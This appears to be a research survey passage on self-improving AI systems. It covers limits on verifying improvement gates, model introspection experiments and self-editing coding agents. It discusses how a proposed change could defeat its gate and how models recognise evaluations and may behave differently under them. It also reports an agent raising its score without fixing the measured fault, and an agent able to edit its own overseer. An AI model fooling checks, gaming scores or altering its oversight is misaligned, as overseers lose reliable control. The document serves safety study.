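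Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. Once $p$ is fixed, "scores higher than $p$" is a property of what $q$ computes, so Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect test for it. Their proof adds an explicit candidate, which formalizes the practical problem that a proposer able to anticipate the gate may produce changes that pass without serving the designer's goal. The proof also works for other scores, such as average reward or success rate on a benchmark, provided the score depends only on what a program computes and ranks at least one program above another. It also covers groups of interacting agents, because a single program can simulate them all. The paper comes with Lean proofs of its three main theorems.

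### Searching, tossing coins and keeping secrets

Rejecting $q$ may do little harm, because a rejected $q$ outputs 1. The proposer could instead offer a plain program that outputs 1, which a gate could easily accept. A self-improving system doesn't have to judge every candidate correctly if it can find one improvement whenever the proposer offers any.

The second theorem shows that no program can do this for every proposer. The searcher receives the current program $p$ and the proposer's code, and it must always stop and either return one of the proposals or report that it has found no improvement. Moser and colleagues construct a proposer whose first proposal, $q$, runs the searcher and outputs 0 if the searcher chooses $q$ and 1 if it doesn't. All the other proposals are $p$ itself. If the searcher chooses $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$. If it doesn't, $q$ outputs 1 and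 is a real improvement, which the searcher has missed by either returning $p$ or reporting that there is no improvement.

A gate that uses randomness can't avoid the limit set by the first theorem. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always stops and gives the wrong answer with a probability of at most one third. Another program could work through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the probability of acceptance and accept the candidate if that probability is at least one half. This second program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which the theorem rules out.

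Keeping the gate's code secret can stop a proposer from constructing the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy may also become less effective over time, because a proposer that sees which changes pass can learn to predict the gate. A gate with memory can still be defeated, because the first theorem provides a bad candidate for each state the gate can be in.

None of these results shows how often a gate fails. A secret gate that makes mistakes only on candidates nobody ever proposes would work well in practice.

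### What a proof-based gate misses

The Gödel machine and Amin's reflective tower accept a change only if it comes with a proof. This kind of check is sound if its axioms are true, but it cannot be complete. Moser and colleagues show that, for their score, it misses infinitely many real improvements.

A program can list every pair $(p,q)$ that the gate would ever accept by generating and checking all possible proofs. Suppose this list included every real improvement. Fix $q$ as a program that outputs 1. Then $p$ would appear on the list with $q$ exactly when $p$ fails to output 1 on input 0. We could therefore find out whether any given $p$ outputs 1 on input 0 by running $p$ and watching the list at the same time, until either $p$ output 1 or the pair $(p,q)$ appeared. But by Rice's theorem, no procedure can settle this for every program, so the gate must miss some improvements. It must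 in fact miss infinitely many, because if it missed only a finite number, we could add them to the list by hand and repeat the argument.

With this score, the missing proofs are about the old program, $p$. If $q$ outputs 1, or $p$ stops with some other output, a record of the run proves it. But if $p$ runs forever, there may be no proof that it does. In practice, someone whose agent never answers would be unlikely to wait for a proof before replacing it. With a safety requirement, the missing proofs are about the successor, $q$, because a gate that requires a proof that $q$ never outputs DELETE on any input will reject infinitely many programs that never do.

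A gate can miss infinitely many improvements and still accept infinitely many others. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) describes a gate that accepts only changes small enough to be provably safe. If the current system has a safety margin $m$, and each unit of change to its parameters can shift its behaviour by at most $L$, any change smaller than $m/L$ keeps it within the margin. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a gate of this kind accepted about 35 percent of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided its estimate of $L$ was correct.

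### What a time limit restores

Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting what the gate has to check. They replace $J$ with a time-limited score $J_T$, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 within $T$ steps and 0 otherwise. They also limit the number of proposals and the time spent generating each one.

The searcher can now run the current program and then each proposal for up to $T$ steps, and return the first proposal that scores higher than the current program. This search always stops, returns only improvements and finds one whenever the list contains one. With 100 proposals, and limits of a million steps for generating each proposal and a million for testing it, the programs it runs take at most 201 million steps in total, including a million for testing the current program.

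The self-defeating candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than $T$ steps. It can't finish in time, so it scores 0 whatever it would eventually output. The limits can vary with the agent and the proposer, as long as the searcher calculates them before it starts.

The same method can handle agents that interact with an environment, but only if the actions, observations and number of steps are finite, the agent's computation at each step is limited, and the searcher can calculate the environment's probabilities and rewards exactly. Even then, the search may take too long to be practical. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there can be $10^{20}$ histories to consider.

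### Five accepted updates that halve the true score

The recovered guarantee covers only the time-limited score, and only one update at a time. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score but lower the true score.

Suppose a program has six versions, numbered 0 to 5, and each is tested on the same ten tasks. A version's true score is the number of tasks it eventually gets right, and its measured score is the number it gets right within $T$ steps. Version $i$ answers the first $i$ tasks correctly and immediately, gets the last $i$ wrong, and answers the remaining $10 - 2i$ correctly, but only after idling for $T + 1$ steps.

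| Version | Right and fast | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one slow task and breaks another. A gate that judges the measured score perfectly accepts all five updates. This happens without self-reference or any attempt to fool the gate. Rejecting updates that break a passing task would not help, because the broken tasks had never passed.

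Because the two scores agree at version 5, running that version under the longer limit reveals the loss only if someone also runs an earlier version under the same limit. Moser and colleagues recommend re-evaluating with a larger limit from time to time. But the larger limit can also miss losses, and they don't establish how fast drift can grow when the proposer adapts to the schedule.

Whether this drift is harmful depends on why the time limit exists. If users need an answer within $T$ steps, version 5 is much better than version 0. If the limit exists only to keep tests short, the system has lost half its ability.

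### Whether safety survives the next change

Safety can also be lost in a single modification. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) models modification as a fixed procedure $\Phi$ that turns each program $x$ into its next version, $\Phi(x)$. It proves that, for certain procedures, no algorithm can decide in advance for every $x$ whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, "keeps its status under $\Phi$".

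The theorem requires $\Phi$ to turn programs that compute the same function into successors that compute the same function as each other. Real edits often depend on how the code is written, so they may not meet this condition. The theorem also requires that a program with no outputs is unsafe and stays unsafe, and that at least one safe program becomes unsafe.

The theorem does not establish Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that, even if a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and $\Phi$ changes a program so that it runs forever on every input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows the present program is safe also knows that the next version will not be. All the undecidability in this example comes from not knowing whether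 the present program is safe.

The conclusion does hold for some other procedures. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0. Let $\Phi$ produce a version that, on input 0, first runs the old version on input 1 and outputs 0 if that run halts. We can know that the old version is safe without knowing whether it halts on input 1, so predicting whether the next version is safe is as hard as the halting problem. What we can know about a successor therefore depends on which changes the system can make to itself.

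Even if a system tests every new version, it can accept versions that fail on untested inputs. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series in which version $t$ passes all the tests numbered 0 to $t$ and fails on every later input. If a new version starts work before its check is finished, it acts for a while without approval.

### Chains of supervisors

Developers might use a second AI to supervise the first, a third to supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no such chain can give an unconditional guarantee. A supervisor able to judge everything a general system might do must be a general system too. If it also modifies itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will remain reliable. The AI at the top of the chain also has no supervisor. A weaker supervisor that checks only a fixed set of inputs will miss a change that affects only other inputs.

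Designers can avoid some of these assumptions. A supervisor doesn't have to modify itself, and it doesn't need to be as capable as the system it supervises if that system has to supply proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The argument about missed changes applies to supervisors that look only at outputs. A supervisor that reads the code might detect an instruction to behave differently outside the tests, although this is much harder with a neural network's weights. The chain still has to end somewhere, and in Amin's tower it ends with starting policies that someone outside has to verify.

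### Whether only narrow systems can be certified

Gumbau Mezquita goes further than these results and concludes that an algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, which makes the system narrow rather than general. But the theorems are worst-case results. They rule out a single method that works for every program, but they don't rule out a proof about a system designed with that proof in mind. Programs in Amin's tower can add new behaviour indefinitely, and under the right starting policies every change preserves existing results. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting the permitted changes can put a system outside the theorem, though this somewhat limits its ability to improve.

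*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building systems from components already proven to have a desired property. If designers combine these components only in ways that preserve the property, they can build infinitely many systems that have it. In one of the paper's designs, a judging program examines each output of an AI model and replaces any that it rejects with a default output that it approves. If the model always stops, which a time limit can ensure, the system never gives an output that the judge rejects.

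The model inside the filter can be as general as its designers like, and it can rewrite itself as long as it can't alter the filter, the judge or the time limit. The filter's guarantee still holds as the model changes, so the strong conclusion is false as stated. However, the guarantee is only as good as the judge. A programmer can easily write a judge that checks whether an output is a number between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write one that recognizes every harmful action.

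Gumbau Mezquita objects to relying on finite machines that always stop. One such machine can be checked in principle, though the check may take far too long, but a safety guarantee would have to cover every finite machine that the system might become. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. This is another limit on methods for arbitrary statements, but a particular statement can still be provable. The claim about the filter, for example, has a short proof that works for a machine of any size.

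Designers can also involve a person. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems cover only automatic gates, not those that consult a human. But human reviewers may face a similar limit. Fox defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could compute anything a physical process can. If this is true of human brains, a candidate could in principle simulate the reviewer and do the opposite of what the reviewer expects. Nobody can build such a candidate today, so a human reviewer is in much the same position as a secret gate.

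The theorem does not cover human reviewers, but they still overlook flaws in long, complicated changes. Unlike an automatic gate with a fixed score, though, they can question the score itself. In the drift example, someone using the system might notice that tasks it once completed slowly now fail, even as the measured score keeps rising.

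## What language models know about themselves

The first requirement for deliberate self-modification is a self-description that the system can read. A language-model agent can easily meet this requirement, because its prompts, notes and control code are ordinary text. An agent built on a downloadable model may also be able to open the file that holds its weights. The second requirement is a correct account of how the self-description produces behaviour, which is much harder to give for the weights than for the text.

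Llama 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights. A reader who could take in ten million numbers at a time would need 7,000 sittings to read them all, and would still know very little about how the model behaves. No weight is labelled with the behaviour it affects, and a habit such as apologizing too often may depend on a great many weights, each of which also affects other behaviour. The only general way to find out how the weights make the model behave is to run it, and each run shows only what it does with one input.

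People know things about themselves without studying their neurons, so a model might too. But asking a model about itself is not enough to show that it does, because it can produce a convincing answer from its training text alone, which includes many descriptions of human inner life and of earlier AI systems. If a model reports that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers, it may be repeating what people have written about language models in general.

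Models' explanations of their own answers also give reason to doubt how well they know themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct answer to every example question was listed first. The models began to favour the first answer but gave other reasons for their choices. When models used hints that Chen and colleagues had planted in prompts, their written reasoning mentioned the hints in only a minority of cases.

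### Predicting their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, proposed a stricter test. They defined introspection as a model correctly reporting a fact about itself that a stronger model with the same training data does not report. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to predict properties of their own answers. For instance, they asked a model what the second character of its reply would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". They checked the prediction by separately giving the model the unfinished sentence. They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could just complete the sentence.

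They then trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour and compared the two on sets of prompts they had kept out of the training. Neither model could write out any reasoning first.

| What the models had to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
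| Whether hints or doubts would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

The first two rows are the evidence for introspection. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000.

The self-trained models also became better at predicting how often their answers would vary, although their training examples contained only the most likely answer, with no frequencies. If a model asked to name an animal outputs "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should predict a 70 percent chance that the second letter is "a". On a task with animal names, self-training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training another model on the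 same record reduced the gap only to 21.3.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally that it would answer "Fuji" and then reading off the second letter, "u". This would explain why the method fails for longer outputs. Models could not predict the main character of a story they would write, or even the length of a response, better than by guessing the most common answer. The ability is also of limited use, because anyone can find the second letter by running the model.

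One experiment by Binder and colleagues comes close to self-modification. After training GPT-4o to predict itself, they changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. The model's predictions about itself had therefore changed with its behaviour, at least in part. However, the changed model made these predictions. An agent deciding whether to accept an edit needs a prediction from the old version before the edit is made, and Binder and colleagues did not test that.

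Work from 2026 has narrowed the claim that models have special knowledge of themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, of about 8 billion weights each, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Both improved substantially, but each could predict the other model as well as that model could predict itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how often they would behave in certain ways across a range of evaluations. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when the models had only an abstract description of an evaluation, and 0.19 when they had a record of their past behaviour. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outsider, reached 0.28.

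Other results suggest that models have some privileged access to themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model read an explanation of another model's behaviour and then tried to predict how that other model would behave. Explanations helped more when they came from the model being predicted than when they came from other models, even stronger ones. Some of that advantage may come from the model having seen its own written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which produce no such reasoning, also had the advantage. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in the most capable models, though the skill does not transfer easily between models or tasks.

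Model size may account for part of the disagreement. The kind of question probably matters too, since Binder and colleagues had already found no advantage in predicting whether a model would give in to doubts. A model's advantage also doesn't extend to everything it computes in a single step. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about grammar matched their own sentence probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. A good record of a new version's behaviour and an outside analyst currently seem more reliable than the version's own forecast for deciding whether to accept it.

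### Habits that nobody described to them

Betley and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can describe a habit it has learned only from examples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports their finding that a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure", although its training included no such description.

This ability would be useful to a system that changes its own weights by training on examples, because a habit can enter through the examples without anyone intending it. A developer could ask the new version what has changed. However, the answer need not come from anything like inspecting the habit. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced the effect with a very small change to a model. Part of a network multiplies its input by a large table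 of weights $W$, and they replaced the table with

$$W' = W + ab^{\top},$$

where $a$ is a single column of numbers and $b^{\top}$ a single row. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, this means choosing 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Whatever the input, the addition can only push the result along the one direction $a$, by an amount that depends on the input. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed direction to the model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the new behaviour.

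A simple reading is that training strengthens something like "insecure", which then affects both the code and what the model writes about itself. The self-report would be accurate because it shares a cause with the code, even though the model hasn't examined how it writes code. Such a report is still useful to a developer, but Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the awareness is specific to a domain, so a correct report about code doesn't guarantee a correct report about, say, financial advice. They warn that models with this ability might also be better at hiding what they can do during an evaluation.

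### Concepts inserted into a model's activity

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, took a more direct approach in 2025. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on to the next. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. The difference $v$ stands for the concept "all caps". Adding it to the activations $h$ during an unrelated conversation gives

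$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Lindsey told the model, Claude Opus 4.1, that someone might be injecting thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it noticed any. At the best settings it detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials.

The design addresses one sceptical explanation, that the model infers the injection from its own output. In the successful trials, the model reported an injection before the concept appeared in anything it wrote. The model could have learned the phrases for such a report from its training text, but not that an injection had just taken place.

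Other explanations remain open, and researchers spent much of 2026 on them. One is that injection makes a model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion weights by adding questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injection pushed the model towards yes on these questions as well as on questions about the injection, so a yes from a model of this size does not prove that it detected anything. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found little sign of such a bias in the Qwen and Llama models it tested with 821 concepts. The models never reported an injection in 80 trials without one. When a concept was injected, they often detected the injection but named the wrong concept, giving common words such as "apple" and "dog".

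A harder objection is that the models detect that something is odd without detecting that the oddity is inside them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reproduced Lindsey's pattern in two of three downloadable models. If that pattern counted as introspection, Llama 70B would have considerably more of it than Claude. But the models also frequently reported an injection when the researchers manipulated the prompt instead of the activations. Offering "someone manipulated the prompt" as a possible answer didn't help them tell the two apart. The paper concludes that passing the original test is not enough to show introspection, but it does not conclude that these models lack it.

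A model's text can also understate what is happening inside it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), models carried a signal of an earlier injection, but it weakened in the final layers, just before output. Wording also mattered a great deal. Giving Llama 70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, while a similar document helped a Qwen model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that detection was fairly robust to wording and came largely from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

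Together, these experiments make it hard to argue that every self-report merely repeats training text. But they fall far short of showing that models meet the second requirement. A model that notices a disturbance in one conversation may still be unable to predict how a lasting change to its weights would alter its behaviour, and such a change could also affect its ability to notice disturbances.

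### Accounts from outside the model

Interpretability research studies a neural network's parts and activity directly to work out what happens inside it. If it succeeded completely, a model could read the resulting account of itself and would not need to introspect. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued such an account for years. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

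Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates from preliminary audits that about 90 percent of neurons in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model have one main function, and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had put the interpretable share at about 1.7 percent. The new figure would be a large advance if it holds up. But a list of what each neuron does doesn't yet explain how neurons jointly produce a decision, or how the model will behave after one of them is changed.

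Lindsey reports better progress with translating internal activity into text. One method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May, uses two further copies of the model. The first, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a written description. The second, $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies so that

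$$R(V(h)) \approx h.$$

Leaving important information out of a description makes the rebuilding harder, so the descriptions tend to grow more informative. But this training doesn't directly reward truth or clarity. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, or $V$ could add false details that $R$ learns to ignore. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model took a situation to be a test without mentioning it.

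Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools are becoming more necessary because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Their main limitation for self-modification is that they describe the model's state on a particular input. They may show what the current version is doing, but a proposed change to the weights produces no activations to translate until someone makes the change and runs the modified model.

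### Knowing that it is a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be undergoing an evaluation. Such a test mostly shows how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested, so it is weaker evidence of what the model will do when it believes the consequences are real.

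In Moser and colleagues' proof, the candidate that defeats its gate has to run the gate's code. A model that can recognize tests needs much less information to behave differently under them, but the available figures only partly show whether models do so. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, the awareness changed those choices. The direction matters because a model will look safer than it is if it behaves better when it suspects a test, but may look less safe than it is if it treats the suspected test as a harmless game.

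## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that can't predict the effect of a change to itself can still make the change and test the result. Several coding agents from 2025 and 2026 work this way. They rewrite their scaffold, the software around the language model, and leave the model's weights unchanged. They rely on scores from programming tests instead of the proof that the original Gödel machine required.

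Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that coding agents cannot, in practice, prove that a change to their own code will help. A tool for running tests, for example, might help an agent in one setup and hinder it in another, and the only practical way to find out is to try it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with a single agent built around Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. SWE-bench tasks come from real problem reports in Python projects, and an agent solves a task if its changes pass the project's tests. The Verified subset contains tasks that people have confirmed are solvable. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most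 of its tasks involve writing a single file.

A round on SWE-bench goes as follows.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement in a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to another 140.
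5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent in step 1 is random, but it favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solved and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved 50 percent of its tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solved only 40 percent but has no children gets about 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick it.

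After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
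| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The third row separates the effect of self-improvement from that of ordinary search. The SWE-bench score rises by 19 points with an editor that never changes, and by another 11 when each agent edits itself. Most of the gain therefore comes from trying many edits and keeping the good ones. The two runs didn't have equal resources, since the full run cost about $22,000 and the run with a fixed editor cost about $10,000.

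Removing the archive does more damage, because one bad edit then handicaps every later version. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them and lost the line that led to the best agent.

The agents' edits resemble those a human developer might make. The agents added code to view and replace selected parts of a file instead of the whole file, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model choose the best one.

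The benchmark scores probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the system used the same tasks to select its best agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of whose tasks the search had not used, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. That is a gain of 16.5 points, compared with 24 on the tasks used in the search.

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, so its edits were useful beyond SWE-bench tasks. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, this agent scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent. The edits from the agent that evolved on Polyglot helped less after a change of model. They had suited OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet they raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent.

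### What the system could not change

An agent could edit any of its own Python code, including its prompts, its tools and the order in which it did things. It could not change:

- the language model's weights;
- the rules for choosing parents and keeping children;
- the benchmark tasks and the scoring;
- the step in which o1 proposes an improvement;
- the time limits and the sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent's code away from other systems.

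Zhang and colleagues note that the selection rules are code too, so an agent could in principle edit them. They kept the rules fixed because searching over them as well would have taken far more computation.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* draws a similar boundary. It treats the agents' code and the archive as the part that changes, and the model, the code repositories and the test feedback as outside resources. If those resources stay fixed and a program can use them, one unchanging program with the same access could simulate the whole process, including the edits. Self-editing may find a good agent sooner, but it doesn't extend what the system could compute in principle.

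The gate in step 5 is very permissive. The benchmark score influences which agents have children, but a low score never removes an agent from the archive. Because the system keeps its old versions, an observer can predict that the best recorded score will never fall, but not which edits will raise it or what else those edits will change. An archive that keeps weak programs may also keep unsafe ones. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an agent's score rose even though the agent hadn't fixed the fault the score was supposed to measure.

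### A simpler loop

At about the same time, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, described a system called SICA, in which the best agent so far always makes the next edit. The last row of the table above imitates this rule. SICA's definition of "best" includes cost and speed as well as accuracy:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right).$$

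Here $p$ is the agent's score on a problem, from 0 to 1, $c$ is the cost in dollars and $t$ is the time in seconds. If the agent hasn't finished after 300 seconds, the system stops it and halves its result. Solving a problem in 240 seconds for $5 is worth 0.675. Failing in 60 seconds for $1 is worth 0.425, so an agent gets considerable credit for failing quickly and cheaply.

Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000. On 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks, the starting agent solved 17 percent and the best later version 53 percent. The score was 47 percent in round 9, fell to 27 percent in round 13 and peaked in round 14. With only 50 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by 7 points, so the highest score among 16 versions may be partly luck. Some researchers have proposed statistical acceptance rules to deal with this noise.

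Robeyns and colleagues also caution that the five-minute limit probably made the first agent's score understate what its language model could do. Much of the early improvement came from editing files faster. The gain is real for anyone who needs answers within five minutes, but it doesn't mean the agent became three times as good at programming.

SICA improved little on tasks that depend mainly on reasoning, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The o3-mini model alone scored 87 and 79 percent on two such tests, while the initial agent, which was built partly around o3-mini, averaged 76 percent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added code interrupted reasoning the model already did well. They also found that early ideas tended to shape later ones, so a poor first suggestion could make a whole run worse.

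SICA includes an overseer, a language model that checks the running agent every 30 seconds and can cancel it if it gets stuck or strays from its task. The agent can edit the overseer's code, so anyone relying on the overseer as a safeguard would have to confirm after each edit that it still works, or move it outside the editable code.

Other agents change themselves while they are running. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, from Yin and colleagues, as the first self-referential agent framework based on a language model. According to Ren and colleagues, it uses monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program in memory without restarting it. Changes take effect immediately, much as they can in reflective programming languages. Robeyns and colleagues point out that Gödel Agent's special tools modify only small parts of the agent, and that its developers tested it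 on language and mathematics instead of general programming. Ren and colleagues also describe Live-SWE-agent, which improves its tools while it works on a software problem.

Whether self-editing is worth the cost depends partly on how fast the underlying models improve. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that the best systems passed 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified in late 2024 and 70 percent by late 2025. A developer could have gained more by waiting for a better model than by running a self-editing search on an old one. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) studied systems in which one agent repeatedly designs and tests others, and found that the gains rarely justified the cost. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine's results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet show that a better scaffold can sometimes make a large difference after a model upgrade.

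### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA both favour agents that score well on programming tasks, assuming that good programmers will also produce good successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. After each run, they calculated the correlation between the score used to judge an agent and the best score that any of its descendants reached. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA. On Polyglot, it was 0.383 and 0.274, respectively.

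An agent's own score is therefore a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Wang and colleagues instead judge each agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The idea comes from the biologist Julian Huxley, after whom they named the system. Their estimate of an agent's promise is

$$\frac{\text{tests passed by the agent and all its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by the agent and all its descendants}}.$$

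An invented family tree shows how this can reverse a ranking. Each agent has taken ten tests.

```
Start: 4 passed
├── A: 6 passed
│   ├── A1: 5 passed
│   └── A2: 4 passed
└── B: 5 passed
    ├── B1: 7 passed
    └── B2: 9 passed
```

A scores higher than B on its own. But A's clade passed 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 of its 30 tests, or 50 percent, while B's clade passed 5 + 7 + 9 = 21 of 30, or 70 percent, so B is the better choice for another edit by the clade measure. The measure adds information only once an agent has children. B2 has none yet, so its clade measure is just its own score, 90 percent.

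For each agent, the system draws a random but plausible pass rate based on the passes and failures in the agent's clade. It then edits the agent with the highest draw, which may not be the one with the highest percentage. The draws vary widely when a clade has few test results, so the system can still choose agents from little-tested branches. As the budget runs out, the draws vary less and the system concentrates on the branches that have done best.

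The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from editing. It assigns one test at a time, mostly to agents that have done well so far, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new child a whole batch of tests, even if the child fails the first nine. The number of agents in the Huxley-Gödel Machine grows roughly as the number of tests to the power 0.6, which gives about 55 agents after 800 tests.

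To check the clade measure, Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing each agent's best descendant, because the measure would otherwise have included part of what it was meant to predict. The measure's correlation with that descendant's score was 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. These correlations give more weight to agents whose estimates are based on more tests. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation drops to 0.512, only slightly above SICA's 0.444, while the Polyglot correlation rises to 0.873.

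They then ran all three systems from the same starting agent, with a budget of 800 tests each.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

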